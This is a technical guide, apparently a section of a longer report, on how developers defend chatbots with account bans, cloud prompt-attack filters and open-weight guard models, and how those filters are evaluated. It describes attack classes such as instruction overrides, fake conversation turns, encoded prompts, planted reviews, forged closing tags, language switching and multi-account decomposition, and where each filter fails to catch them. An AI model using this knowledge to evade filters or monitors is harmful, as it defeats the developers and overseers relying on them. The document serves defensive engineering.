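To ban a user, a developer has to know which messages come from the same person, so OpenAI advises developers to make users register and log in. It adds that linking the login to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account may help, and that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

OpenAI checks the identity of some developers, but this doesn't replace developers' checks on their own users. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's check verifies organisations, not individual users.

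The shop can then attach a safety identifier, a string that stands for one customer, to each request. According to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*, the identifier replaces an older field called `user`. OpenAI tells developers to create it by hashing the customer's username or email address. A hash function always turns the same text into the same random-looking string, so OpenAI can recognise a returning customer without learning who she is.

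If a developer uses plain hashes of email addresses as identifiers, anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches. Mixing in a secret key prevents this. An internal customer number is also better to hash than an email address, because the identifier then stays the same when the customer changes email address. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID, but this changes with each new session.

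According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI still described this process in terms of GPT-5, although the code samples beside it used the newer GPT-6.1 Terra. The process probably applies to later models too, because in June the relevant heading in OpenAI's *Safety checks* read "GPT-5 and forward".

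Identifiers let OpenAI act against a single customer. It may first delay that customer's answers while it runs extra checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier, and all later requests that use it fail. OpenAI currently does this for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, so the shop has to handle refund fraud itself.

Suppose one of the shop's 10,000 customers keeps asking how to make a pathogen more infectious. Without identifiers, OpenAI can see only that the requests come from the shop. OpenAI warns the shop, which has about a week to find the customer in its own logs before all 10,000 lose the chatbot. With identifiers, OpenAI can block that customer without affecting the others. However, it can still withdraw access from an organisation whose users repeatedly break its policies.

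OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier, so innocent customers have little recourse. The shop could give a wrongly blocked microbiologist a new identifier, but that would look much like a blocked user returning through a new account, which OpenAI asks developers to prevent.

OpenAI's rules for its specialised security models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, are less strict. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, the loss of access is temporary, and developers can contact support to have it restored before a seven-day period ends. If the developer sends user identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation.

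Anthropic also accepts hashed identifiers but lets developers decide whether to send them. It suggests that before slowing down or banning a repeat offender, developers tell the user that the repeated attempts break the usage policy. An attacker who gets this warning learns that the developer has noticed him, which is a real drawback. But the warning also gives a gardener who keeps asking about poison for tree stumps a chance to explain herself before she loses her account.

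Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but this rate is weak evidence of how many bans were mistaken, because most people who lose an account never appeal.

### Attackers with many accounts

A ban closes only one of an attacker's accounts. If a shop bans customers after three flagged attempts, an attacker who needs 300 would have to open 100 accounts. A script could do that in an afternoon if each account needs only a free email address, but most people would give up if each one needed its own payment card.

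Well-funded attackers can use many accounts and replace the ones that get banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One reseller ran a network of over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. The companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, not to jailbreak it, but a jailbreaker could rent the same kind of network.

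Some of the accounts shared payment methods or sent synchronized requests, which helped Anthropic connect them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also argues that switching between accounts can create detectable patterns, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make throwaway accounts harder to get.

The problem is harder when no single request looks bad. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who obtain harmless-looking pieces of a forbidden task through separate accounts and assemble them elsewhere. If three accounts each ask one innocent question and the provider cannot link them, its records are the same whether the accounts belong to three strangers or to one person, so no analysis of the requests can distinguish the two cases.

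Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 such tasks. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of innocent requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many innocent requests. They concluded that a provider needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity or control over how people use the answers.

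### The Guardrails library and its jailbreak check

Developers who don't want to write all these checks themselves can use Guardrails, OpenAI's open-source library. It is designed to replace the software they already use to call OpenAI's models, so the checks run automatically on each call. The built-in checks OpenAI lists include moderation and detection of personal data, off-topic messages and jailbreaks.

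The jailbreak check fills the gap that the Moderation API leaves. It uses a language model to check up to the last ten turns of the conversation for manipulation, such as attempts to override the developer's instructions or disguise a request, so it may catch the fake message from head office. OpenAI says the check ignores harmful requests that involve no manipulation and leaves those to moderation, so a developer who installs only one of the two lacks protection against what the other is meant to catch.

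The model returns a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the library acts if the score reaches a threshold that the developer sets. OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* gives test results for four models from 2025:

| Model running the check | ROC AUC | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% | 3.0 seconds |
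| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% | 7.4 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.928 | 0% | 1.5 seconds |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.813 | 0% | 7.1 seconds |

ROC AUC is the chance that the check gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, with ties counting as half. The default model scored 0.928, well above the 0.5 that guessing would give. But as the next column shows, no threshold that kept its false positives to 1% caught any attacks. This is probably because the model gave its highest confidence score to more than 1% of the harmless conversations, so even the strictest threshold flagged them.

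OpenAI also reports precision, the share of alarms that are correct. When the default model caught at least 90% of attacks, its precision was 96.8%. But half of the test conversations were attacks, so this implies a false positive rate of about 3%. If the garden shop ran a million checks and 0.1% of them involved attacks, the check would catch 900 attacks and raise about 30,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

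When the default model caught 95% of attacks, its precision fell to exactly 50%, the same as if it had flagged every conversation. Raising the threshold to 0.8 or 0.9, as OpenAI advises when there are too many false alarms, can't help much when the model's scores are this crude. Switching to GPT-4.1 looks like the better remedy, though it adds another second and a half of delay.

The near-perfect score for GPT-4.1 should be discounted somewhat. OpenAI drew its 4,000 test conversations from a larger pool in which the attacks came from three existing collections, one of which supplied three-quarters of the total. It created the harmless conversations by having GPT-4.1 expand ordinary single prompts into five-turn dialogues. A model could score well by detecting differences in style between the sources, and GPT-4.1 may have identified text it had generated.

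The prompts used for the harmless dialogues also excluded anything labelled adversarial or harmful, so the test provides little evidence about honest customers who happen to sound suspicious. The test was fixed, with no adaptive attacker. OpenAI includes an evaluation tool in the library so that developers can run the same measurements on their own data.

### Human review and adversarial testing

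OpenAI recommends that, wherever possible, a person review the model's outputs before use, especially for code and in high-stakes fields. Reviewers should know the system's limitations and be able to see the original material. For example, an employee who approves refunds needs the order record as well as the chatbot's summary, because a customer who has fooled the chatbot has also influenced the summary.

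OpenAI doesn't say which outputs to review when reviewing all of them is impossible, how quickly to review them, or what a reviewer should do in doubtful cases. These omissions matter because reviewers' time is limited. At one minute each, the shop's staff would need more than 500 hours to read the roughly 31,000 conversations in a million that the default jailbreak check would flag. After the first few hundred false alarms, they might well start approving nearly all of them without looking, which would be a mistake. Reviewing every refund above £20 would be a smaller job with a clearer purpose.

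Anthropic instead advises having human reviewers look at prompts that a model or moderation service has flagged, so that the developer can restrict users with high violation rates. This happens after the model has responded, so it can't stop the first harmful answer, but the customer doesn't have to wait for the review.

OpenAI also recommends giving users an easy way to report problems and having a person read the reports. This helps with planted reviews and offensive answers, where the user is the victim, but a customer who talks the chatbot into a refund won't report it.

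For adversarial testing, OpenAI tells developers to try both typical inputs and inputs from someone trying to break the application, and to check whether the application wanders off topic or lets users redirect it. OpenAI doesn't specify how many attempts to make, what failure rate is acceptable, whether testers should adapt their attacks to the defences or when to test again. Since OpenAI can upgrade the moderation model without the developer changing anything, the shop should keep its test messages and rerun them on a schedule.

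## Cloud filters from Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer filters as part of their cloud services. Developers see only a few settings and a result, whereas those who use OpenAI's Guardrails library can read its code and choose the model that does the checking. The cloud filters take little work to set up, but several do nothing until the developer turns them on or marks up the text correctly. The "High" setting is the strictest at Amazon but the most lenient at Google.

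### What Prompt Shields looks for

Prompt Shields is part of Foundry, Microsoft's service for renting models and building applications on them. Microsoft distinguishes user prompt attacks, which come from the customer, from document attacks, its name for indirect prompt injections. It lists four classes of user attack:

- attempts to change the system's rules, for instance by telling the model to disregard them
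- invented conversation turns inside a single message, meant to confuse the model about what has already happened
- role-play, which gives the model a persona without its usual limits
- encoding, which uses ciphers or unusual formats to get around the rules

A message disguised as a policy change from head office would fall into the first class. A false claim to have returned a lawnmower fits none of the classes, because the customer is lying about a fact, not trying to change the model's rules. Microsoft's description of role-play also covers messages that attribute emotions or opinions to the model, so a customer who asks how the chatbot is feeling might conceivably trigger the filter.

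The filter checks documents for the same four classes and for six kinds of harmful command, such as commands to steal data or spread malware. The planted review that asks for card details would count as fraud.

Microsoft lets developers scan at up to four points: the user's input, the model's tool calls, the tools' results, and the final output. Prompt Shields checks for user attacks only in the input, and for document attacks in the input and in tool results. Scanning tool results works only for agents (applications in which a model chooses and uses tools) built with Foundry's agent service, and Microsoft still labels it a preview.

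If the garden shop calls a model directly, its software has to put the reviews in the prompt and mark where the documents begin and end, because otherwise the filter can't distinguish a review from the rest of the prompt. Of the customer's messages, the filter checks only the latest, according to Microsoft, so it could miss an attack spread over ten messages. Each scanning point adds only about 50 to 100 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for OpenAI's default jailbreak check.

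Microsoft's default policies include the check for user attacks but do not list the one for document attacks, so a shop that keeps the defaults should assume that its reviews are not being checked. An agent's own guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the underlying model. If a developer writes a custom guardrail for the agent and forgets to include tool results, those results go unscanned, even if the model's guardrail covers them.

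After each scan, the application receives two true-or-false values. `detected` is true if the filter found an attack, and `filtered` is true if it also blocked the text. In annotate mode, a detected attack gives `detected: true` and `filtered: false`, and the model answers as usual unless the shop's own code prevents it. In block mode, both values are true and the request fails. A developer who counts attacks in annotate mode using only `filtered` will therefore miss all the attacks the filter detected.

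Annotating is useful during a trial period because the shop can see which users the filter would have blocked. Microsoft offers annotation without blocking for models but not for agents, so a shop with an agent would have to run its trial on a test copy.

### Spotlighting

Prompt Shields has an optional extra for documents, called Spotlighting, which rewrites each document in base-64 before the model reads it. Base-64 is a standard way of writing any data with an alphabet of 64 characters. The encoder takes three bytes, or 24 bits, and splits them into four groups of six bits. Six bits can take 2⁶ = 64 values, so each group becomes one character, and every three bytes of the original become four characters. In plain English text one character is one byte, so the length of a product manual with 30,000 characters becomes

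30,000 × 4/3 = 40,000 characters

The number of tokens probably grows by more than a third. Models have single tokens for many common words, but base-64 text contains few familiar fragments, so the model splits it into shorter pieces. If the manual averages four characters per token in English and two in base-64, it grows from 7,500 tokens to 20,000. Microsoft doesn't charge for Spotlighting itself, but the developer pays for the extra tokens, and a long document may exceed the model's input limit.

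The encoding is meant to make the model give the document less weight than the instructions around it. As with JSON encoding, a forged closing tag doesn't work, because Spotlighting encodes the whole review, including the tag, so none of it looks like the developer's own text.

The model still has to decode the review to answer a question about it, and it decodes the planted instruction along with it. The protection again depends on how the model responds to the format, and attacks adapted to Spotlighting have succeeded in tests.

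Spotlighting has a known side effect: the model sometimes mentions base-64 in its answer, which would confuse customers. Microsoft suggests using the system prompt to tell the model not to. Spotlighting is off by default and works only through Microsoft's Chat Completions interface. It has no effect on agents, even if the developer adds it to an agent's guardrail. This is a serious gap, because agents tend to read more untrusted text than other applications.

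### Why Amazon needs the developer's tags

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, rents out models through a service called Bedrock and sells a set of filters for it called Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes one filter meant to detect jailbreaks, prompt injections and "prompt leakage", in which a user tries to get the model to reveal its instructions.

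Developers' own instructions make attacks harder to detect. In a typical system prompt, the developer tells the model what it is, how to behave and what to talk about. A user's attack often has the same form but gives the model a different job. In AWS's example, a bank's developer tells the model that it is a banking assistant, and a user tells it that it is a chemistry expert. A filter that processed both as one text could flag the bank's instructions as an attack and block every request.

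The developer therefore puts a tag before and after the user's text, and the filter checks only the text between them. The developer ends each tag with a suffix of up to 20 letters and digits. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* recommends a new random suffix for every request. If the suffix never changed, a customer who discovered it could type the closing tag and put the attack after it, where the filter wouldn't check it. Guessing a random 20-character suffix is impractical, since upper- and lower-case letters and digits allow about 7 × 10³⁵ combinations.

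When an application calls a model through `InvokeModel` or `InvokeModelWithResponseStream` without tags, Bedrock does not filter prompt attacks, though its other filters check the whole prompt. Missing tags are therefore easy to overlook. A developer who tests the guardrail with a violent message will see it block the message, and may well assume that the jailbreak filter is working too. A third interface, Converse, uses a field in the request instead of tags.

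AWS suggests that developers may want to save money and time by leaving out earlier messages that the filter has already checked, and search results from trusted sources. Leaving out earlier messages makes it harder to catch an attack that builds up over a conversation. The shop can reasonably leave out its own manuals, but it should tag reviews, because anyone can write one. It should also test whether tagging reviews helps, because AWS defines all three kinds of prompt attack as things that users write.

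### Strength, tiers and unfiltered reasoning

AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that Bedrock rates its confidence that a message belongs in a category as none, low, medium or high. Developers set the strength of each filter using the same four words, which is confusing because a stronger filter blocks messages at lower confidence ratings. Raising the strength therefore blocks more attacks but also more harmless messages from customers.

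Developers can also choose a detect-only mode, in which the filter reports what it found but lets the message through. The report includes the confidence rating, so the shop can collect ratings for a few weeks and work out what each filter strength would have blocked.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails offers its filters in two tiers, Classic and Standard. Classic, the default, supports English, French and Spanish, according to *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a June 2025 AWS post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub. Standard supports more than 60 languages and handles typing errors better, but adds a modest delay. Only Standard detects prompt leakage, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*.

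The choice of tier matters even if all of a shop's customers write in English. An attacker can choose to write in Polish because the Classic filter doesn't support it and the main model probably understands it. Before switching to Standard, the developer has to agree to cross-Region inference, which lets AWS process the text in a different region. A shop that has promised to keep customers' data in one country needs to check where AWS may process the text.

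Neither the content filters nor the prompt-attack filter checks the reasoning that many current models write out before their answer, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A model might set out part of a forbidden procedure in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer, and the filters would check only the refusal. The simplest precaution is to hide the reasoning from customers.

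If the shop turns on Bedrock's logging, blocked content appears in the logs in plain text, as AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns. The logs help staff investigate an attack, but they would also contain any card number that a filter kept out of the conversation.

In June 2026 AWS added an API with separate checks for jailbreaks, prompt injections and prompt leakage (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). It returns a number from 0 to 1 for each check the developer requests, which allows finer thresholds than low, medium or high. AWS's *GuardrailChecksPromptAttackResultEntry* calls it a severity score. It's unclear what makes one jailbreak more severe than another, or whether a score of 0.6 means an attack is likely or dangerous.

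### Gemini's safety settings

Google offers its Gemini models through the Gemini API, which is aimed at individual developers, and through Google Cloud. Google's *Safety settings* describes five adjustable filters in the Gemini API, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. All five are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Some protections, such as those against content that endangers children, are always on.

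These filters act on the probability that content is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Google gives the example of two sentences, one about a robot punching someone and one about a robot slashing someone. The filter might give the sentence about punching a higher probability of being unsafe, although most people would consider slashing worse. Even a strict threshold can therefore let through very harmful content if the filter gives it a low probability of being unsafe.

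Google Cloud's filters score probability and severity separately. By default, they block a response if either score reaches the threshold, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Developers can choose to use probability alone. Google Cloud's web console uses only probability, so a developer who tests the filters there and then deploys an application with the default method may find that the filters block more responses than they did in testing.

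The jailbreak filter on Google Cloud is free but off by default. A developer can collect scores without blocking anyone by choosing the setting `BLOCK_NONE`, although Google restricts who may use it. The `OFF` setting returns no scores.

The shop should send each of its test messages several times, because the same prompt can produce different filter results. Google's samples in Python, Java and Go all tell Gemini 2.5 Flash to be as mean as possible and ask what to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The harassment filter gives the three responses probabilities of 0.72, 0.46 and less than 0.001. At the same threshold, it blocks the first two and passes the third, probably because the model wrote a different answer each time.

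Google does not update these content filters for a model version it has already released. A threshold that the shop has tuned will therefore work the same way until the shop changes models, but the filter won't improve during that time either. OpenAI does not promise this stability for its Moderation API.

### How Model Armor works

Google also sells Model Armor, a separate filter that works with any company's models, including those on other clouds. The application sends the customer's message to Model Armor and, if it passes, to the model. The application then has Model Armor check the model's answer before the customer sees it. The developer sets the filters and thresholds in a template, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends separate templates for messages and answers.

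Model Armor's thresholds set how much confidence is required to flag a message. "High" requires near certainty, while "Medium and above" and "Low and above" require progressively less. For jailbreaks, Google recommends starting with "Medium and above" in most applications and moving to "High" if there are too many false alarms.

A developer can set Model Armor to inspect messages only or to block them as well. Inspection alone is useful for trials, but the results go to Google's logging service, so a developer who hasn't turned on logging won't see them. Even in blocking mode, Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the software that called it has to stop the message. A developer who writes a custom integration and ignores the verdict therefore gets no protection.

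Model Armor checks each message separately from the rest of the conversation. It also doesn't decode text in base-64 or other encodings, so an encoded attack, one of Microsoft's four classes of attack, may pass unless the encoding itself looks suspicious. Adaptive attackers have beaten both Model Armor and Spotlighting in tests.

### What "High" means

Prompt Shields has no threshold, since it returns only true or false. Microsoft's filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm do have one, based on severity. A developer who moves from one company's filters to another's can easily set the threshold backwards:

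| Filter | What the threshold measures | Effect of choosing "High" |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence | Blocks the most |
| Gemini API | Probability | Blocks the least |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Probability, or probability and severity | Blocks the least |
| Model Armor | Confidence | Blocks the least |
| Microsoft's content filters | Severity | Blocks the least |

Microsoft's overview of guardrails describes "High" as flagging only the most severe content but labels it the most restrictive setting, which must be a mistake. Microsoft also advises developers to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds, but following that advice would give them the most lenient setting.

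### Moving the threshold

Whatever a score measures, the threshold decides which mistakes the filter makes. Suppose the shop runs a jailbreak filter without blocking and its staff then label 2,000 messages by hand, 40 of which turn out to be attacks:

| Filter's rating | Attacks | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18 | 2 |
| Medium | 10 | 18 |
| Low | 7 | 140 |
| Negligible | 5 | 1,800 |

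The shop can add up the rows to see what each threshold would have done:

| Threshold | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Customers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 18 | 22 | 2 |
| Medium and above | 28 | 12 | 20 |
| Low and above | 35 | 5 | 160 |

Moving from "High only" to "Medium and above" stops 10 more attacks and blocks 18 more customers, or 1.8 blocked customers per extra attack stopped. The next step stops 7 more attacks but blocks 140 more customers, or 20 per extra attack stopped. If each blocked customer costs the shop £2 in phone support, the first step is worth taking when a successful attack costs more than £3.60, and the second when it costs more than £40.

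The shop's refund tool should check orders in ordinary code. A typical successful attack then produces only offensive text, such as a rude poem, and the middle threshold looks better than the strictest. The strictest might be justified if users could persuade the chatbot to issue any £50 refund. Where the filter allows it, the shop should set a separate threshold for more serious harms.

These costs are too low for live traffic, where attacks are rarer than the 2% in the sample. If only 0.1% of real messages are hostile, the first step blocks about 37 customers for each extra attack it stops, and the second about 410. If each blocked customer costs £2, an attack would have to cost more than about £73 to justify even the first step.

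The estimates are also rough because the test used only 40 attacks. The middle threshold blocked 70% of them, but the true rate for attacks like these could plausibly be between 55% and 82%. The filter rated five attacks as harmless, so no threshold would stop them without blocking everyone, and an attacker who keeps trying is looking for messages like these.

### Testing a filter from outside

The three companies' documentation says little about how accurate these filters are. Google describes the risk of false positives at Model Armor's three thresholds as "very low", "moderate" and "high", without numbers. AWS calls its Standard tier "more robust" than Classic. It also advertises that Guardrails blocks up to 88% of harmful text and image content, but that figure is a best case and is not specific to jailbreaks. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists eight languages in which the company trained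 and tested the filter, and tells customers to do their own testing.

Customers can follow this good advice without access to the filter's internals, because all three companies let developers submit text to a filter without calling a model. The shop could send the same labelled messages to each filter and compare the results. It would learn more from this than from any of the descriptions above, though a fixed test can't show how well a filter works against someone who changes their attacks in response to it.

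Measuring performance on live traffic is harder. Staff can read the flagged messages and count the false alarms, but missed attacks are mixed in with the unflagged messages. If 0.1% of messages are attacks and the filter misses half of them, staff would have to read about 2,000 unflagged messages to find one missed attack. Some companies can't read these messages at all because they have promised customers that no person will read them.

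Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, propose a way to monitor a filter without reading the messages. The three researchers, who work at Microsoft, train a second model to estimate whether the filter's decision was correct. If x is the message, ŷ is the filter's decision and y is the true label, the second model estimates

P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

It learns from public collections of messages whose labels people can check, and then evaluates the filter's decisions on private messages without access to the filter's internals.

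To test the idea, Faulkner and colleagues ran about 46,500 attacks and harmless texts from 13 collections through three open-weight guard models that stood in for commercial filters. They repeatedly trained the second model on 12 collections and tested it on the one left out, because real traffic will differ from any training set. Averaged over the collections, the guard models were right only 58%, 68% and 69% of the time.

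The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt. For the weakest guard model, it correctly judged whether a decision was right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for trusting every decision. For the other two guard models, the best version reached 79% and 83%.

This doesn't obviously need a new method. A message is either an attack or not, so anyone who knows whether the filter was wrong also knows the right label. A second model that judges 84% of the decisions correctly is therefore an 84% accurate filter. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being far more capable than the guard models it was checking. Faulkner and colleagues compared its checks with trusting every filter decision, but asking GPT-5.4 to classify the messages itself would have been the more telling comparison.

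Scores from smaller models were useful for ranking decisions. A company could accept the highest-scoring decisions and send the rest to a slower check. With the best ranking for each guard model, it could accept 24% to 36% of decisions with an error rate of at most 10%, or 38% to 52% with an error rate of 15%. Across all decisions, the error rate was 33% to 44%.

The scores were much worse as probabilities. Even in the best case, the second model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so a company could not average the scores to learn how often its filter is right.

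Faulkner and colleagues also tried a version for cases where not even a machine may read the messages. It replaces each message with 3,072 bits that give only a rough indication of its meaning, with random noise added. This version worked poorly, as the company could accept only 14% of one guard model's decisions and less than 2% of the others' at a 10% error rate.

The shop would also find its filter hard to improve on, because almost all the messages it receives are harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of them is already right about 99% of the time, so a second model would have to be even more accurate to do better than the filter alone. In the tests of the weakest guard model, GPT-5.4 brought no improvement on the only one of the 13 collections made up entirely of harmless requests, which is the closest to a shop's ordinary traffic.

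## Open-weight guard models, alone and combined

A developer who wants more control than a cloud filter offers can download a guard model and run it. Customers' messages then stay on the developer's servers, and the filter changes only when the developer changes it. But the developer has to pay for the hardware, and attackers can download the same model. They can test attacks on their own copy for weeks without sending the application a message, so the developer's account limits and logs won't catch this testing.

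### A small classifier for overridden instructions

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 scores how likely a message is to be "malicious" and does not generate text. Meta publishes it in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Even the larger version is about a hundredth the size of a small chat model.

The model's documentation, Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, defines "malicious" narrowly. A message is malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, even if its subject is harmless and it is unlikely to succeed. The fake policy change from head office might qualify. A plain request for weapon instructions wouldn't, and a planted review that politely asked for card details might not either. The first version had a separate label for text that could make a model follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful.

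Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, or about 380 words. The larger version takes 92 milliseconds to check that much text on an A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, and the smaller one takes 19. The developer has to split longer texts and can check the pieces in parallel. A 5,000-token web page makes ten pieces, or a few more if they overlap to avoid cutting an instruction in half.

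| Version | ROC AUC (English) | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% |

The first version, like OpenAI's default jailbreak check, usually ranked attacks above harmless messages but did badly at a strict threshold. Meta attributes the improvement to training that now penalises the model for being too confident about harmless prompts.

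Meta suggests the smaller version for developers who have limited computing power and handle only English. Attackers can switch languages, as with Amazon's Classic tier, and the smaller version's ROC AUC falls to 0.942 outside English.

Both versions were trained on known attacks, including public jailbreak collections. Meta tested them on other data but warns that attackers may find ways around them. Adaptive attackers have done so in tests.

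### Fixed categories of harm

Llama Guard is a language model that classifies the content of a conversation as "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, gives the code of the category violated. The newest version, Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, has 12 billion parameters, runs on a single GPU and handles images as well as text. Its 14 categories range from violent crimes to false information about elections.

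The category for specialised advice covers claims that dangerous activities are safe, so a chatbot would violate it by telling a customer that it was safe to clear a jammed mower with the engine running. None of the categories covers a chatbot inventing a discount.

The model answers in words, but developers can still set a threshold on a score. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, which describes the previous version, this score is the probability of the first token in the model's verdict.

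Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of violations in English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of non-violating ones. In seven other languages, it caught only 43% of violations and wrongly flagged 3% of non-violating answers.

Developers can use Llama Guard to check user messages, the main model's answers or both. Checking only answers gives the main model a chance to respond safely to a harmful request, for instance by refusing politely. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking user messages prevented more violations than checking answers but also raised the overall refusal rate more.

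### A guard that reads the shop's policy

A guard with fixed categories may need retraining when the rules change. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice but refuse diagnoses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids retraining by reading the developer's policy along with the text it judges. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies.

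OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four parts for a policy: instructions, definitions, criteria and short examples close to the borderline. A very short one for the shop might read:

```
INSTRUCTIONS: Judge the chatbot's answer. Return only 1 if it
  breaks this policy, or 0 if it does not.
DEFINITIONS: The only "listed offer" is free delivery over £75.
VIOLATES (1): The answer promises any saving that is not a
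  listed offer.
SAFE (0): The answer states the listed offer or declines to
  give a discount.
EXAMPLES: "I can take £20 off for you." -> 1
  "Delivery is free because you've spent £80." -> 0
```

Neither Prompt Guard nor Llama Guard can enforce this rule. OpenAI advises against vague words such as "usually" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best in early tests, although the model can handle about 10,000. Putting several policies in one prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

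In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger version got 46.3% of test items right and the smaller one 43.6%, against 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. These numbers look terrible because an item counted as right only if the model gave the correct verdict under every policy in the prompt. With five policies and independent errors, 86% accuracy on each would give

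0.86⁵ ≈ 47%

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform the model. The model's reasoning also makes it slow, so OpenAI runs small classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to its internal version.

More worryingly, the models were less able than the ordinary models they were based on to resist user messages that tried to make them say a phrase the system message had forbidden. In OpenAI's tests, the smaller version resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary model, and the larger version resisted 73% of the time, compared with 78%. This weakness matters here because a guard receives the customer's text as a user message. OpenAI considers it less important, since users shouldn't be chatting with a guard.

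OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists two sizes of the gpt-oss-safeguard model. The larger has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion for each token, while the smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. Using only some of the parameters saves time, but all of them have to fit in memory. The larger version needs one H100, an expensive data-centre chip, while the smaller fits in 16 gigabytes, according to TechInformed.

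| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 22 or 86 million | 12 billion | 21 or 117 billion |
| Work per check | One score, in 19 or 92 milliseconds | A few words | Written reasoning, then a verdict |
| What it looks for | Attempts to override instructions | 14 kinds of harmful content | Whatever the policy forbids |
| What the developer can set | Threshold | Threshold | Policy, form of verdict, amount of reasoning |

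The guard that accepts the most detailed instructions isn't necessarily the most accurate at general safety. Suleymanov and colleagues compared guards on eight test datasets. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model from the research institute Allen AI, averaged 86% accuracy. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 82%, Llama Guard 4 77% and Llama Guard 3 75%. The ordinary gpt-oss-20b model, prompted to reason about safety, reached 85%, so gpt-oss-safeguard's special training brought no advantage on these tests.

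### From public prompts to new ones

Scores like these may overstate how well the guards work, because most of the test data is public and developers may have trained on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 145 were written for the study and the rest were public.

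Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model tested, with 85.3% of its verdicts correct, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

A likely cause of Qwen3Guard's fall is contamination, which means that a model has trained on the test questions or close copies of them. Many of the public jailbreaks dated from 2022 and 2023, and guard developers collect this kind of material, as Meta did for Prompt Guard. A guard that has seen a prompt labelled as an attack can recognise its wording without learning much about attacks in general. It would then do very well on old prompts and badly on new ones.

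Young acknowledges that the results can't prove this. The new prompts also differed from the public ones, many of which were openly harmful or used well-known tricks. Most of the new ones gave a business or research reason for the request, and some were hardly attacks at all. In one, a customer asked a shop to accept a late return after a death in the family. In another, the user asked which household chemicals should never be mixed. Young counted a guard as wrong if it passed either prompt, though many developers would want it to pass both. Rewording the public prompts would have been a better test for contamination.

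The proportion of harmless prompts differed too. By Young's totals, it was 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that passed nearly everything would lose accuracy on the new set without getting any worse at catching attacks. The published figures allow a rough correction, assuming that each guard passed harmless prompts equally often in both sets:

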